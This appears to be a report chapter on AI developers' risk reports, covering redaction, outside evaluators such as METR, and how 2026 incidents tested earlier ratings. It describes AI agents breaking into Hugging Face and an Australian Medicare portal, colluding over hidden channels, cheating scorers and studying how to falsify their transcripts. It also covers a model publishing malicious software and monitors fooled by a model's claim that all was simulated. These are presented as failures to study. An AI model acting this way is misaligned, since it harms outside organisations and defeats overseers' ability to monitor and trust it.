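Publishing a risk report in full has drawbacks. In its pilot report, Anthropic gave two grounds for redacting text: publishing it would directly increase the risk of misuse, or would reveal commercially sensitive information without enough public benefit to justify doing so.

Withholding information on the first ground usually leaves out little that a decision maker needs. A biosecurity official can judge a filter from the fact that attackers got past it on three questions out of eight, without seeing the questions. The second ground is more of a problem, because a rating can depend on commercially sensitive facts, such as how much AI speeds up a company's research. The company also decides for itself how much the public would benefit from disclosure.

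In the August report, Anthropic redacted an entire incident that Claude, in its review, considered among the most informative about the models' alignment. Claude argued that the company could have published an abstract version. That seems right in principle, since a sentence on what kind of model was involved, how serious its behaviour was and whether anyone caught it at the time would often be enough. But outsiders can't tell whether even that sentence would have revealed too much in this case.

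Public officials have also had trouble getting details. In a follow-up letter about the attacks on real systems, Rep. Casar's office listed questions that it thought Anthropic had not fully answered. The questions included which models and what period the company's review of 141,006 test runs covered, and how close one model had come to obtaining funds. Knowing the models and period would help officials judge how thorough the review was, and it's hard to see how that information could help an attacker.

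California's law partly solves this problem. Developers may redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger security, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, and keep the original for five years. It would also help if they stated whether the removed evidence made the risk look higher or lower, so that readers could tell whether the public version was more reassuring than the full one.

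### The use of 186 pages

Anthropic's February report was just over 100 pages long. Its August report was 186 pages, which takes more than six hours to read at two minutes a page. Mowshowitz, who read the August report closely, was grateful for it and found almost all of the material meaningfully new, but called it rough to get through. He also wanted a forecast of the risks from future models, but accepted its absence partly because the report was already so long.

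The report's length helps outside critics, who need the detail to find weak arguments, but it also makes important facts easy to miss. The Next Web considered the eleven months without filters the most serious disclosure in the report. That disclosure was in the fourth section, and most of the press coverage led with the misalignment rating.

A short list of changes at the front of a report would help readers more than cutting the evidence. It could give each changed rating, the reason for the change, and every safeguard that had failed since the last report. The hospital director could stop there, while a security specialist read one section and an outside reviewer read everything. The list would also need dates, because reports can change after publication. For instance, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February section on automated research and expected Anthropic to revise the public version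 afterward.

Anthropic already does something similar on a small scale. Three days after publishing its April update on Mythos Preview, it added a list of corrections to the first page. In one of them, it clarified that its staff had tested only one key component of the monitoring system against simulated attacks. The correction took a few seconds to read and gave anyone relying on that system a good reason to trust it a little less.

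## Independent assessment: who checks the developer's account

A developer that writes a risk report chooses the evidence, interprets it and decides what to leave out. A hospital director who relies on the report can't check any of this. Outside assessors sometimes can, but only as far as the developer lets them see its evidence and publish their findings.

### Tests, reviews and investigations

Outside assessors do three different jobs, and each needs a different kind of access.

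| Job | Question | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Running tests | What can the model do, and how does it behave? | The model itself, preferably before release and without filters, and enough time |
| Reviewing the developer's argument | Does the evidence support the conclusion? | The unredacted report, the documents behind it and answers from staff |
| Investigating inside the company | What has actually been happening? | Internal models, records and employees |

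Suppose outsiders assess the agent that runs the hospital's backups. A tester would put it in a simulated hospital and count how often it switched off its log. A reviewer would ask whether the developer's data support its claim that the agent is unlikely to do this. An investigator would search the developer's records for past attempts and ask engineers what they had seen. An investigator who asked for the filter logs from every platform would have had the best chance of noticing Anthropic's eleven-month filter gap.

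*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) examines what access testers need. With black-box access, testers can only send requests and read the replies, sometimes along with the model's reasoning. Grey-box access adds some internal signals, such as the probability the model gives each possible next word. White-box access lets testers examine everything and train the model further. Black-box testers therefore can't use the most effective remedy for sandbagging in AISI's auditing exercise, which was to train the model on a correct answer.

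The EU's Code of Practice calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term. Charnock and colleagues suggest that black-box access might be enough for a minor update, while white-box access would suit a model much more capable than the last one. They also found that testers often get days instead of weeks. AISI and another evaluator, Apollo, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. If a single run takes nearly two days, as GPT-6 Astra's typically did on Zero Energy, a tester with less than a week has little time to fix a mistake and start again.

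Companies have some good reasons to limit access. Evaluators could leak secrets, or carry know-how from one company to another without meaning to. Charnock and colleagues think companies can probably manage these risks as other industries do, for example with temporary accounts and supervised reading rooms.

Reviewers need documents more than the model itself. For its review of Anthropic's 2025 pilot report, METR received internal materials and written answers to its questions, and interviewed key employees. For the October 2026 review of the misalignment argument, Jurkovic and colleagues had only the internal risk report. With the report alone, a reviewer can find bad reasoning but will struggle to find evidence the developer omitted.

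Access to even one private document can help an outside reviewer check a developer's account. Brinsa reports that after METR read the private version of Anthropic's August estimate of its research speed, it suggested that describing the speedup as "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

### The Frontier Risk Report

METR's Frontier Risk Report on the AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI shows how an investigation can cover several companies at once. Between 16 February and 16 March 2026, METR examined the companies' best internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and private information about how the models were used and the pace of progress. METR wrote a private report for each company, the companies approved which private facts it could disclose, and METR then wrote the public report.

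METR organised its findings by means, motive and opportunity. Means are the harmful actions agents could take, motive is whether they might attempt them, and opportunity is whether an attempt could succeed despite the safeguards. A rogue deployment needs all three. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make it highly robust against a company's security and monitoring.

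The reassuring part of this conclusion therefore depended on the agents' limited abilities. METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months and tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026. A company that wanted longer-lasting reassurance would have to reduce agents' opportunities to start rogue deployments, for example by giving them fewer permissions.

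METR also described the weaknesses of its process, which it said was not designed to provide robust accountability. A company could leave silently at any point before it approved the use of its private information, so outsiders can't tell whether a fifth company took part and withdrew. Suppose five companies joined, each had an independent 20% chance of a seriously embarrassing finding, and any company with such a finding left. There would be a 67% chance of at least one such finding, but the published report would never include any.

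The companies could also redact or anonymise their private information. METR noted a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions, which it admits was a subjective judgement. Some interesting supporting details were removed without a note.

METR also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the main question, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. This probably made it easier to get four competitors to take part, but it means that the report doesn't help a hospital choose between them, and the company with the weakest monitoring faces little pressure to improve.

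But none of the four companies had the right to approve or block the public report. They received a draft a week before publication, and METR made only minor edits in response and stands by its conclusions.

### Evaluators with desks at Anthropic

In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Six METR employees received company equipment and a place to work, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions, but it can require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

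Embedded evaluators, who work inside an AI company, can follow a model through training, watch how the company makes decisions and speak to employees directly. They can also notice problems that nobody mentioned and that a visiting reviewer might not think to ask about. But working with the company's staff every day may lead them to share the staff's assumptions. Bank supervisors who work inside large banks face the same problem, and regulators can reduce it by moving supervisors to a different bank every few years.

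Access also does little for people who don't know what to look for. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, has said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter too, according to EconoTimes.

Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Accenture each expect to spend at least $1 billion on building evaluation capacity over five years. It acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it, and no settled way to fund them. Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate. Accenture might meet that condition and still have a conflict of interest, because it earns money by helping businesses adopt AI. The conflict would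 be worse if much of Anthropic's $1 billion went to Accenture.

### METR's assessment of research speed

METR staff had already been working at Anthropic since August, studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks there, interviewing about 15 employees and examining internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use.

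METR's main measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4. One possible reason is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, in which case part of the apparent acceleration is an error. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models less closely to the tests than its competitors do.

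METR guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration. Lorica also notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

Inside access seems to have changed the result. Mowshowitz points out that public models alone could support the argument that progress had jumped once and then continued at its old rate, but the scores of internal models rule this out. He also reports that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. Investigators who change their minds after seeing private evidence are more convincing than those who find what they predicted, although readers still have to trust their interpretation.

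Readers have to do this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its highest-level conclusions freely. It also had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any finding depended significantly on them. Under this right, it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

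The practice is valuable because a redacted report can otherwise look complete. Someone who saw only the published range of 1.1 to 2.9 might think METR had little basis for settling on "about twice". From the redaction statement, readers learn that METR also relied on evidence they can't see. They still can't check whether METR interpreted that evidence correctly, but they know how much they are taking on trust.

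| METR's work in 2026 | What METR saw | Redactions it disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report | Internal models and private information from four companies | None important to its conclusions, except where the report notes them |
| Review of Anthropic's misalignment argument | Anthropic's internal risk report | None |
| Assessment of research speed | Extensive internal data and about 15 interviews | Most of the most informative evidence |

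Deeper access therefore doesn't necessarily give the public more evidence. The assessors who saw the most at Anthropic had to withhold the most.

### Publishing evidence or verifying claims

Many proposals for outside assessment would have evaluators verify what companies say, for example that they are keeping a promise to slow down. Cotra considers this valuable but thinks it is more important at this stage to produce evidence and publish it. Suppose a company claims to monitor all its AI agents. An evaluator could verify that the monitors are running, and the public would still not know whether they work. If the evaluator instead published the share of planted sabotage that the monitors caught, other people could judge the monitoring for themselves. (METR staff have done some work of this kind, looking for weaknesses in companies' monitoring systems.)

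Cotra gives three reasons to publish the evidence and not only the verdict. First, companies rarely share detailed safety methods with competitors in private, so they learn about each other's methods mainly from public documents. Second, outside scientists need the evidence to help write safety standards, and they have less to gain than company staff from going faster. Third, publication lets people evaluate the evaluators, because a careless or overly friendly evaluator that publishes only a verdict looks much like a good one.

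Evidence useful to a safety researcher may also be useful to a competitor. Anthropic gave this reason for the redactions in November, six weeks after Cotra's essay. If the redacted material would have helped other companies go faster, publishing it could have worsened the problem that METR was measuring. Cotra accepts that evaluators can't publish everything. METR's August report on how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which she worked on, described its methods in an appendix but left out the prompts and code.

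Verification will also become more important if companies agree to limit their progress. A company that secretly broke such an agreement could gain an advantage, so its competitors would want somebody to check compliance. But the companies would first have to decide what to limit and how to measure it, and they would need published evidence to do that well.

### Money, vetoes and goodwill

An assessor that depends on a company's money has a reason to please it. METR runs on donations, has not accepted funding from AI companies, and can't take donations from employees of the leading ones. However, it uses a large amount of free access to their models. The access is worth less to METR than cash because METR can't pay salaries with it, but its research would cost much more without it.

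Anthropic had the right to veto the entire October review of its misalignment argument. It didn't use this right, and the reviewers did not change any conclusions during the publication process. But even an unused veto can affect a review, because the reviewers know about it while they are writing. If companies do use vetoes, the public sees only the reviews that the companies found tolerable. METR's newer agreements, which let companies redact facts but not block conclusions, are a clear improvement.

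METR writes that its work relies on strong relationships with companies, and that this was one reason it let companies leave the Frontier Risk Report silently and challenged relatively few redactions. A company's goodwill is harder to replace than a donor because only a few companies train the most capable models. If one of them refused to give METR access again, METR would lose a large part of what it studies.

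### The dismissal of three researchers at OpenAI

Investigators also need a company's employees to speak freely. On 1 October 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. In its first statement, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026), OpenAI said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures".

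The three disputed this in a public letter, and the company replied on 9 October. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) covers both accounts. OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of clear policies and a breach of trust, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but it gave few details. Korbak said he was told the reason was how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had worked with other companies on making sure AI systems can still be monitored, and the letter said he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

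The public can't settle the dispute without knowing what the researchers shared and what the rules said. Both accounts could also be partly true, since someone can break a confidentiality rule while doing their assigned job.

The researchers fear that the way OpenAI communicated about the dismissals has discouraged open disagreement about safety. Even a modest effect could weaken an outside investigation. Suppose three of a company's 100 safety staff know about a serious problem, and investigators interview 15 of the 100 at random. The investigators have a 39% chance of interviewing at least one of the three. If each of the three has a 50% chance of staying silent for fear of losing their job, the chance that somebody tells the investigators falls to 21%.

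A company could reduce this problem by agreeing in writing, before an investigation starts, what its staff may share with the investigators. Honest employees would then know what they could share, and the company could more easily show that someone had shared more than the agreement allowed.

### Auditors and government institutes with legal powers

The companies in the Frontier Risk Report could withdraw at any time, and Anthropic could redact METR's findings. A public body with legal powers could stop companies from withdrawing and see what was redacted. It could demand documents, punish false answers and read trade secrets without publishing them. Mowshowitz suggests that the US Congress subpoena Anthropic to obtain METR's full report. The EU's AI Act already lets the European Commission demand information from developers and access to their models.

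The law could also require AI companies to hire licensed auditors, as it does for their accounts. Companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators, but a pledge doesn't prevent a company from choosing a lenient one, and a legal duty might not either. In 2000, the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million from auditing the energy company Enron and about $27 million from other work for it. Andersen approved Enron accounts that turned out to be badly wrong. AI auditors would be more independent if a regulator chose them and paid them from a levy on developers.

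Legal powers also don't give a regulator the expertise to know what to ask for. The European AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models for the Commission, pays METR for technical help with assessing the risk of losing control of AI. And a company that cooperates only because the law requires it may send a lawyer to every interview, so a regulator could learn less from interviewing 15 employees than METR did.

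## Predictive record: what evaluations foresaw and what they missed

Predictive validity is how well an evaluation's findings match what later happens. Weather forecasters can easily measure theirs by checking whether it rained on about 30% of the days for which they gave a 30% chance of rain. Evaluators of AI risk can rarely check their predictions so clearly.

A good warning can prevent the event it describes, which makes the warning hard to check. In the earlier hospital example, the developer expected 200 extra attacks without safeguards and 10 with them. If it adds the safeguards and 10 extra attacks follow, the result matches the second estimate, but the first remains untested.

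Catastrophes are also so rare that, as with the epidemic forecasts, decades without one would do little to show whose estimate was right. And a rating such as "very low" can hardly be proved wrong if the developer hasn't attached a number to it.

Smaller incidents are more useful for checking evaluations because they happen more often. In 2026, enough occurred to compare with what developers had written.

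| Incident | What the developer had written | What happened | Who noticed | Had anyone listed the scenario? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal, 19 June | Nothing in a system card, as far as the public record shows: this was an internal agent | An OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website | OpenAI, by 12 August, in a review of old runs | Only in general terms: developers knew that models sometimes overstepped to finish a task |
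| Hugging Face, 11–13 July | GPT-5.6 Sol could not attack hardened targets alone from start to finish | OpenAI's test agents broke into the company's production systems | Hugging Face, which disclosed the attack on 16 July | Partly: METR had warned of rogue agents inside AI companies |
| Malicious package, between April and July | The risk from an earlier model, Mythos Preview, was "very low" | Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software, and 15 real systems ran it | Anthropic, on 24 July, in a review of old runs | No: Anthropic's pathways did not include harm to outsiders during a test |

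### Hugging Face: warnings without a response

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (9 July 2026) rated GPT-5.6 Sol "High" for cyber capability, one level below "Critical", and reported that the model had been "unable to carry out autonomous, end-to-end attacks against hardened targets" in the company's tests. Two days later, OpenAI's test agents were inside Hugging Face's systems.

OpenAI's technical report on the incident attributes most of the attack to an internal research model and a smaller role to GPT-5.6 Sol, so the claim about Sol may still be literally true. But that claim described Sol working alone. In the attack, the agents shared their findings, so a Sol agent could reuse a method another agent had discovered. Testing one agent at a time is a poor way to predict what a large group can do.

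METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), conducted with Redwood Research, found that roughly 1,200 agents had discovered a way to exchange messages, although OpenAI meant to keep them isolated. About 700 of them joined the attack. Many had impossible tasks. OpenAI reports that no model has ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed were among those 198.

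The two investigations differ on why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI describes the agents as looking online for solutions. METR found that they had already worked out how to produce the answers, and attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, in case it rejected answers obtained by cheating. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never built that check, so the agents didn't need the attack in order to cheat.

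Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) shows that OpenAI had ample warning. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, but on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. On 5 July, staff found that agents had taken administrator control of an internal software store. Staff shut the store down and fixed the flaws they knew about. Cyber tests resumed on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again the next day.

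Hugging Face detected the attack itself. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI linked the intrusion to its models on 20 July, after a new alert about its own systems.

An outside evaluation had come close to predicting this. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol and published its results on 26 June, the day agents first took control of the software store. METR detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same set-up. The cheating was common enough that METR's estimate of the model's time horizon rose from 11 hours if cheating counted as failure to over 270 hours if it counted as success. This was a useful warning, since the agents attacked Hugging Face in order to cheat.

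But METR also took the openness of the misbehaviour as a "reassuring sign" that OpenAI would catch catastrophic misalignment, reasoning that a company that notices and reports cheating would probably notice something worse. This was partly right, because OpenAI's monitors did raise alerts. The failure came afterwards, when staff had to decide what the alerts meant and whether to stop the tests. Testing a model cannot show how the company will handle that decision.

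### Medicare: 83 days to a warning email

The Medicare breach happened three weeks before the Hugging Face breach but became public two months after it. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents tabled in the Australian parliament. OpenAI had asked an internal agent to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one agency, the agent broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

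OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after a review of billions of training and evaluation runs. It emailed the agency on 10 September, 83 days after the breach. The email went to an inbox for tips from the public, where staff first saw it a day and a half later. *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* (Kobie, 2026) describes officials as furious about the delay. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that three other government systems may also have been compromised.

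On 28 July, between the breach and its discovery, OpenAI published an update on Hugging Face. Malwarebytes' *OpenAI explains how its AI agent breached Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company had found no evidence of similar behaviour by other models or agents. OpenAI may have accurately described what it had found, but its statement was a poor guide to what had happened. The statement would have been more informative if it had included how many records OpenAI searched and how often the search found known cases.

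### Mythos 5: an incident in old records

In its April risk update, Anthropic rated the risk from misaligned actions by Claude Mythos Preview "very low, but higher than for previous models". The update covered six of the company's eight risk pathways, the ones that concern use inside Anthropic. The company acknowledged that nobody deeply understood what else could go wrong, but argued that these and similar pathways covered the vast majority of the risk.

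Mythos 5, a later model, caused harm in a different way. The prompt for a hacking exercise stated that the model had no internet access, but a set-up mistake had left the connection open. The model published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library where most Python programmers get their software. Anthropic reports that the package was available for about an hour before PyPI's automated security system removed it. One of the 15 systems that ran the package belonged to a security company, and the model used stolen credentials to get further into that company's systems.

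After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 old test runs and found three incidents, including this one, across six runs. The two affected organisations it could reach had noticed nothing.

Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. At that rate, 3,000 tests would have an 88% chance of containing no such case. But the rate depends heavily on the set-up. The rate was 9 in 43 in AISI's test of Mythos 5, where the internet access was deliberate.

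It took time to establish what had happened in these incidents, and anyone who judged a forecast against Anthropic's July account would have used the wrong outcome. On 30 July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had mistaken real systems for part of a simulation. It was also cautiously encouraged that its newest model had stopped once it identified its target as real. Anthropic later withdrew much of this account. When it re-ran Mythos 5 from points in the original transcript, with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model usually carried on until the evidence was unambiguous. The newest model kept attacking in most of its re-runs, so it may have stopped the first time by luck.

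Anthropic admits that its pre-release audits "did not warn us" of misalignment this severe. It had never tried a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs about whether it was real. In one it has since built, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of attempts, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 misbehaved in roughly 30%. So a fairly simple test could have given a warning if someone had thought of it in time.

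### When the test is the hazard

These incidents arose in the developers' own work, where models often run without the usual safeguards, and not from ordinary customers. OpenAI found that its agents' tendency to compromise computer systems could fall more than a hundredfold when the agents ran with the instructions and software that customers get. A system card can therefore accurately describe the released product even when the same model is dangerous in the laboratory.

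A developer's threat model should include its own tests. Impossible tasks deserve particular attention, because a persistent agent that can't solve a problem has a reason to look for a way around it. Developers also need to read the records quickly and use more than one monitor. When Anthropic checked whether its newer monitors would have caught the incidents, its live monitors reliably caught the behaviour. A monitor that reads the model's reasoning afterwards would have missed Mythos 5's behaviour, because the monitor also accepted the model's argument that everything was simulated.

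### Useful warnings and harms that have not appeared

Some of developers' early warnings were right. In April, Anthropic warned that Mythos Preview's hacking skill made it better at working around restrictions. The company also disclosed errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes, and wrote that this level of rigour would not be enough for more capable models. By late July, it had discovered that a more capable model had attacked outsiders through a badly configured test.

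Cyber tests also gave good warning that models were becoming capable of dangerous hacking. In April, Mythos Preview completed AISI's simulated attack on a weakly defended network. In June and July, OpenAI's agents found at least three previously unknown flaws in real software, which OpenAI reported to the developer. But the tests couldn't show that AI developers' own agents would be among the first to use those skills on real companies.

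Forecasts have done best where there are many events to count. OpenAI has a new model answer past conversations to estimate how often it will break the company's content rules. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI predicted that about 8.6 in 100,000 replies would count as harassment. When it tried the method on GPT-5.5, for which it had real data, the typical error was a factor of 1.2.

Other feared harms have not appeared. Anthropic's biological weapons filters were off for eleven months on some platforms, and it found no clearly concerning misuse. In Anthropic's four known incidents, no model tried to copy itself to an outside system, hide its actions or work with other agents. OpenAI's agents, however, cooperated on a large scale and studied how to falsify their own transcripts. METR found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts it examined. The agents were trying to fool the scorer rather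 than human investigators, but similar methods could also mislead people.

### Do the "very low" ratings stand?

The incidents can be read as discrediting the ratings. In *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi (2026), calls the behaviour of OpenAI's agents "exactly what has been predicted", on several levels at once. Anthropic's fourth incident, an attack on real systems involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, happened in January, but Anthropic found it only in August. Its records therefore already contained the attack when it rated the risk of sabotage "very low but not negligible" in February.

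The other reading is that the ratings concerned catastrophe, and none has happened. This is correct but incomplete. The April rating was about making a global catastrophe much more likely. In the worst of the first three incidents, by Anthropic's account, a model got into a database with several hundred rows of real data. None of the four incidents involved Mythos Preview, and in each, the model was still trying to finish its assigned exercise.

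The ratings could still be right, but the incidents weaken the arguments for them. Anthropic relied partly on the claim that it would have noticed warning signs of serious misalignment. If its routine checks had an independent 90% chance of catching each of the four incidents, the chance of missing all four would be one in 10,000, and even with a 50% chance for each, it would be about 6%. The misses were not independent, since the same outside partner had built all the tests, but they are still good evidence that the checks were much weaker than they needed to be.

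This affects the risk of catastrophe too, because a company that misses a clumsy attack for months could also miss the early stages of a more dangerous one. So raising the rating to "low" was reasonable, even though the harm so far has been modest. In October, METR's view was that the risk was low mainly because the models' abilities were limited. That fits the record better than an argument that relies on Anthropic noticing problems.

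### Forecasts to register in advance

Developers could make such disputes easier to settle by publishing forecasts about smaller events. Each forecast would need a probability or a range, a deadline, a precise definition of the event and somebody outside the company to judge the result. These would be good candidates for the next six months:

| Forecast | What the result would help to show |
|---|---|
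| How many outside systems the company's models will enter without permission | Whether its tests are properly sealed off |
| What share of those incidents staff will discover within a week | Whether a lack of known problems is good evidence of safety |
| What share of deliberately planted sabotage the monitors will catch | Whether the monitors can support a low rating |
| How often the next model will overstep its limits in a test that outsiders design | Whether good results on the company's own tests carry over to new ones |

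Suppose a company puts the chance of at least one unauthorised entry at 5%, and its critics put it at 40%. If an entry happens, the evidence favours the critics by 8 to 1. If none happens, it favours the company by about 1.6 to 1. One forecast seldom settles much, but twenty could. The usual way to combine them is the Brier score, which is the average of

(p − o)²

where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. In this example, an entry would cost the company 0.90 and its critics 0.36, while a clean six months would cost them 0.0025 and 0.16. A company couldn't improve its expected score by giving a probability it didn't believe.

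The method of measurement also has to stay the same. OpenAI published forecasts for GPT-5.5 but then changed its process too much to check them fairly. It has promised to prioritize such checks in future system cards. Running the old process alongside the new one for one more release would solve the problem.

Companies should also state in advance which events would change a rating. In its April update, Anthropic wrote that "many findings" could make parts of its assessment inapplicable to a future model, but didn't specify any. It could have promised to raise the rating if one of its models broke into a real organisation. Whoever judged whether this had happened would need access to the company's records, because a company that doesn't look for break-ins can easily report none. By April, such a break-in had already happened, but Anthropic would have truthfully answered that it knew of none.
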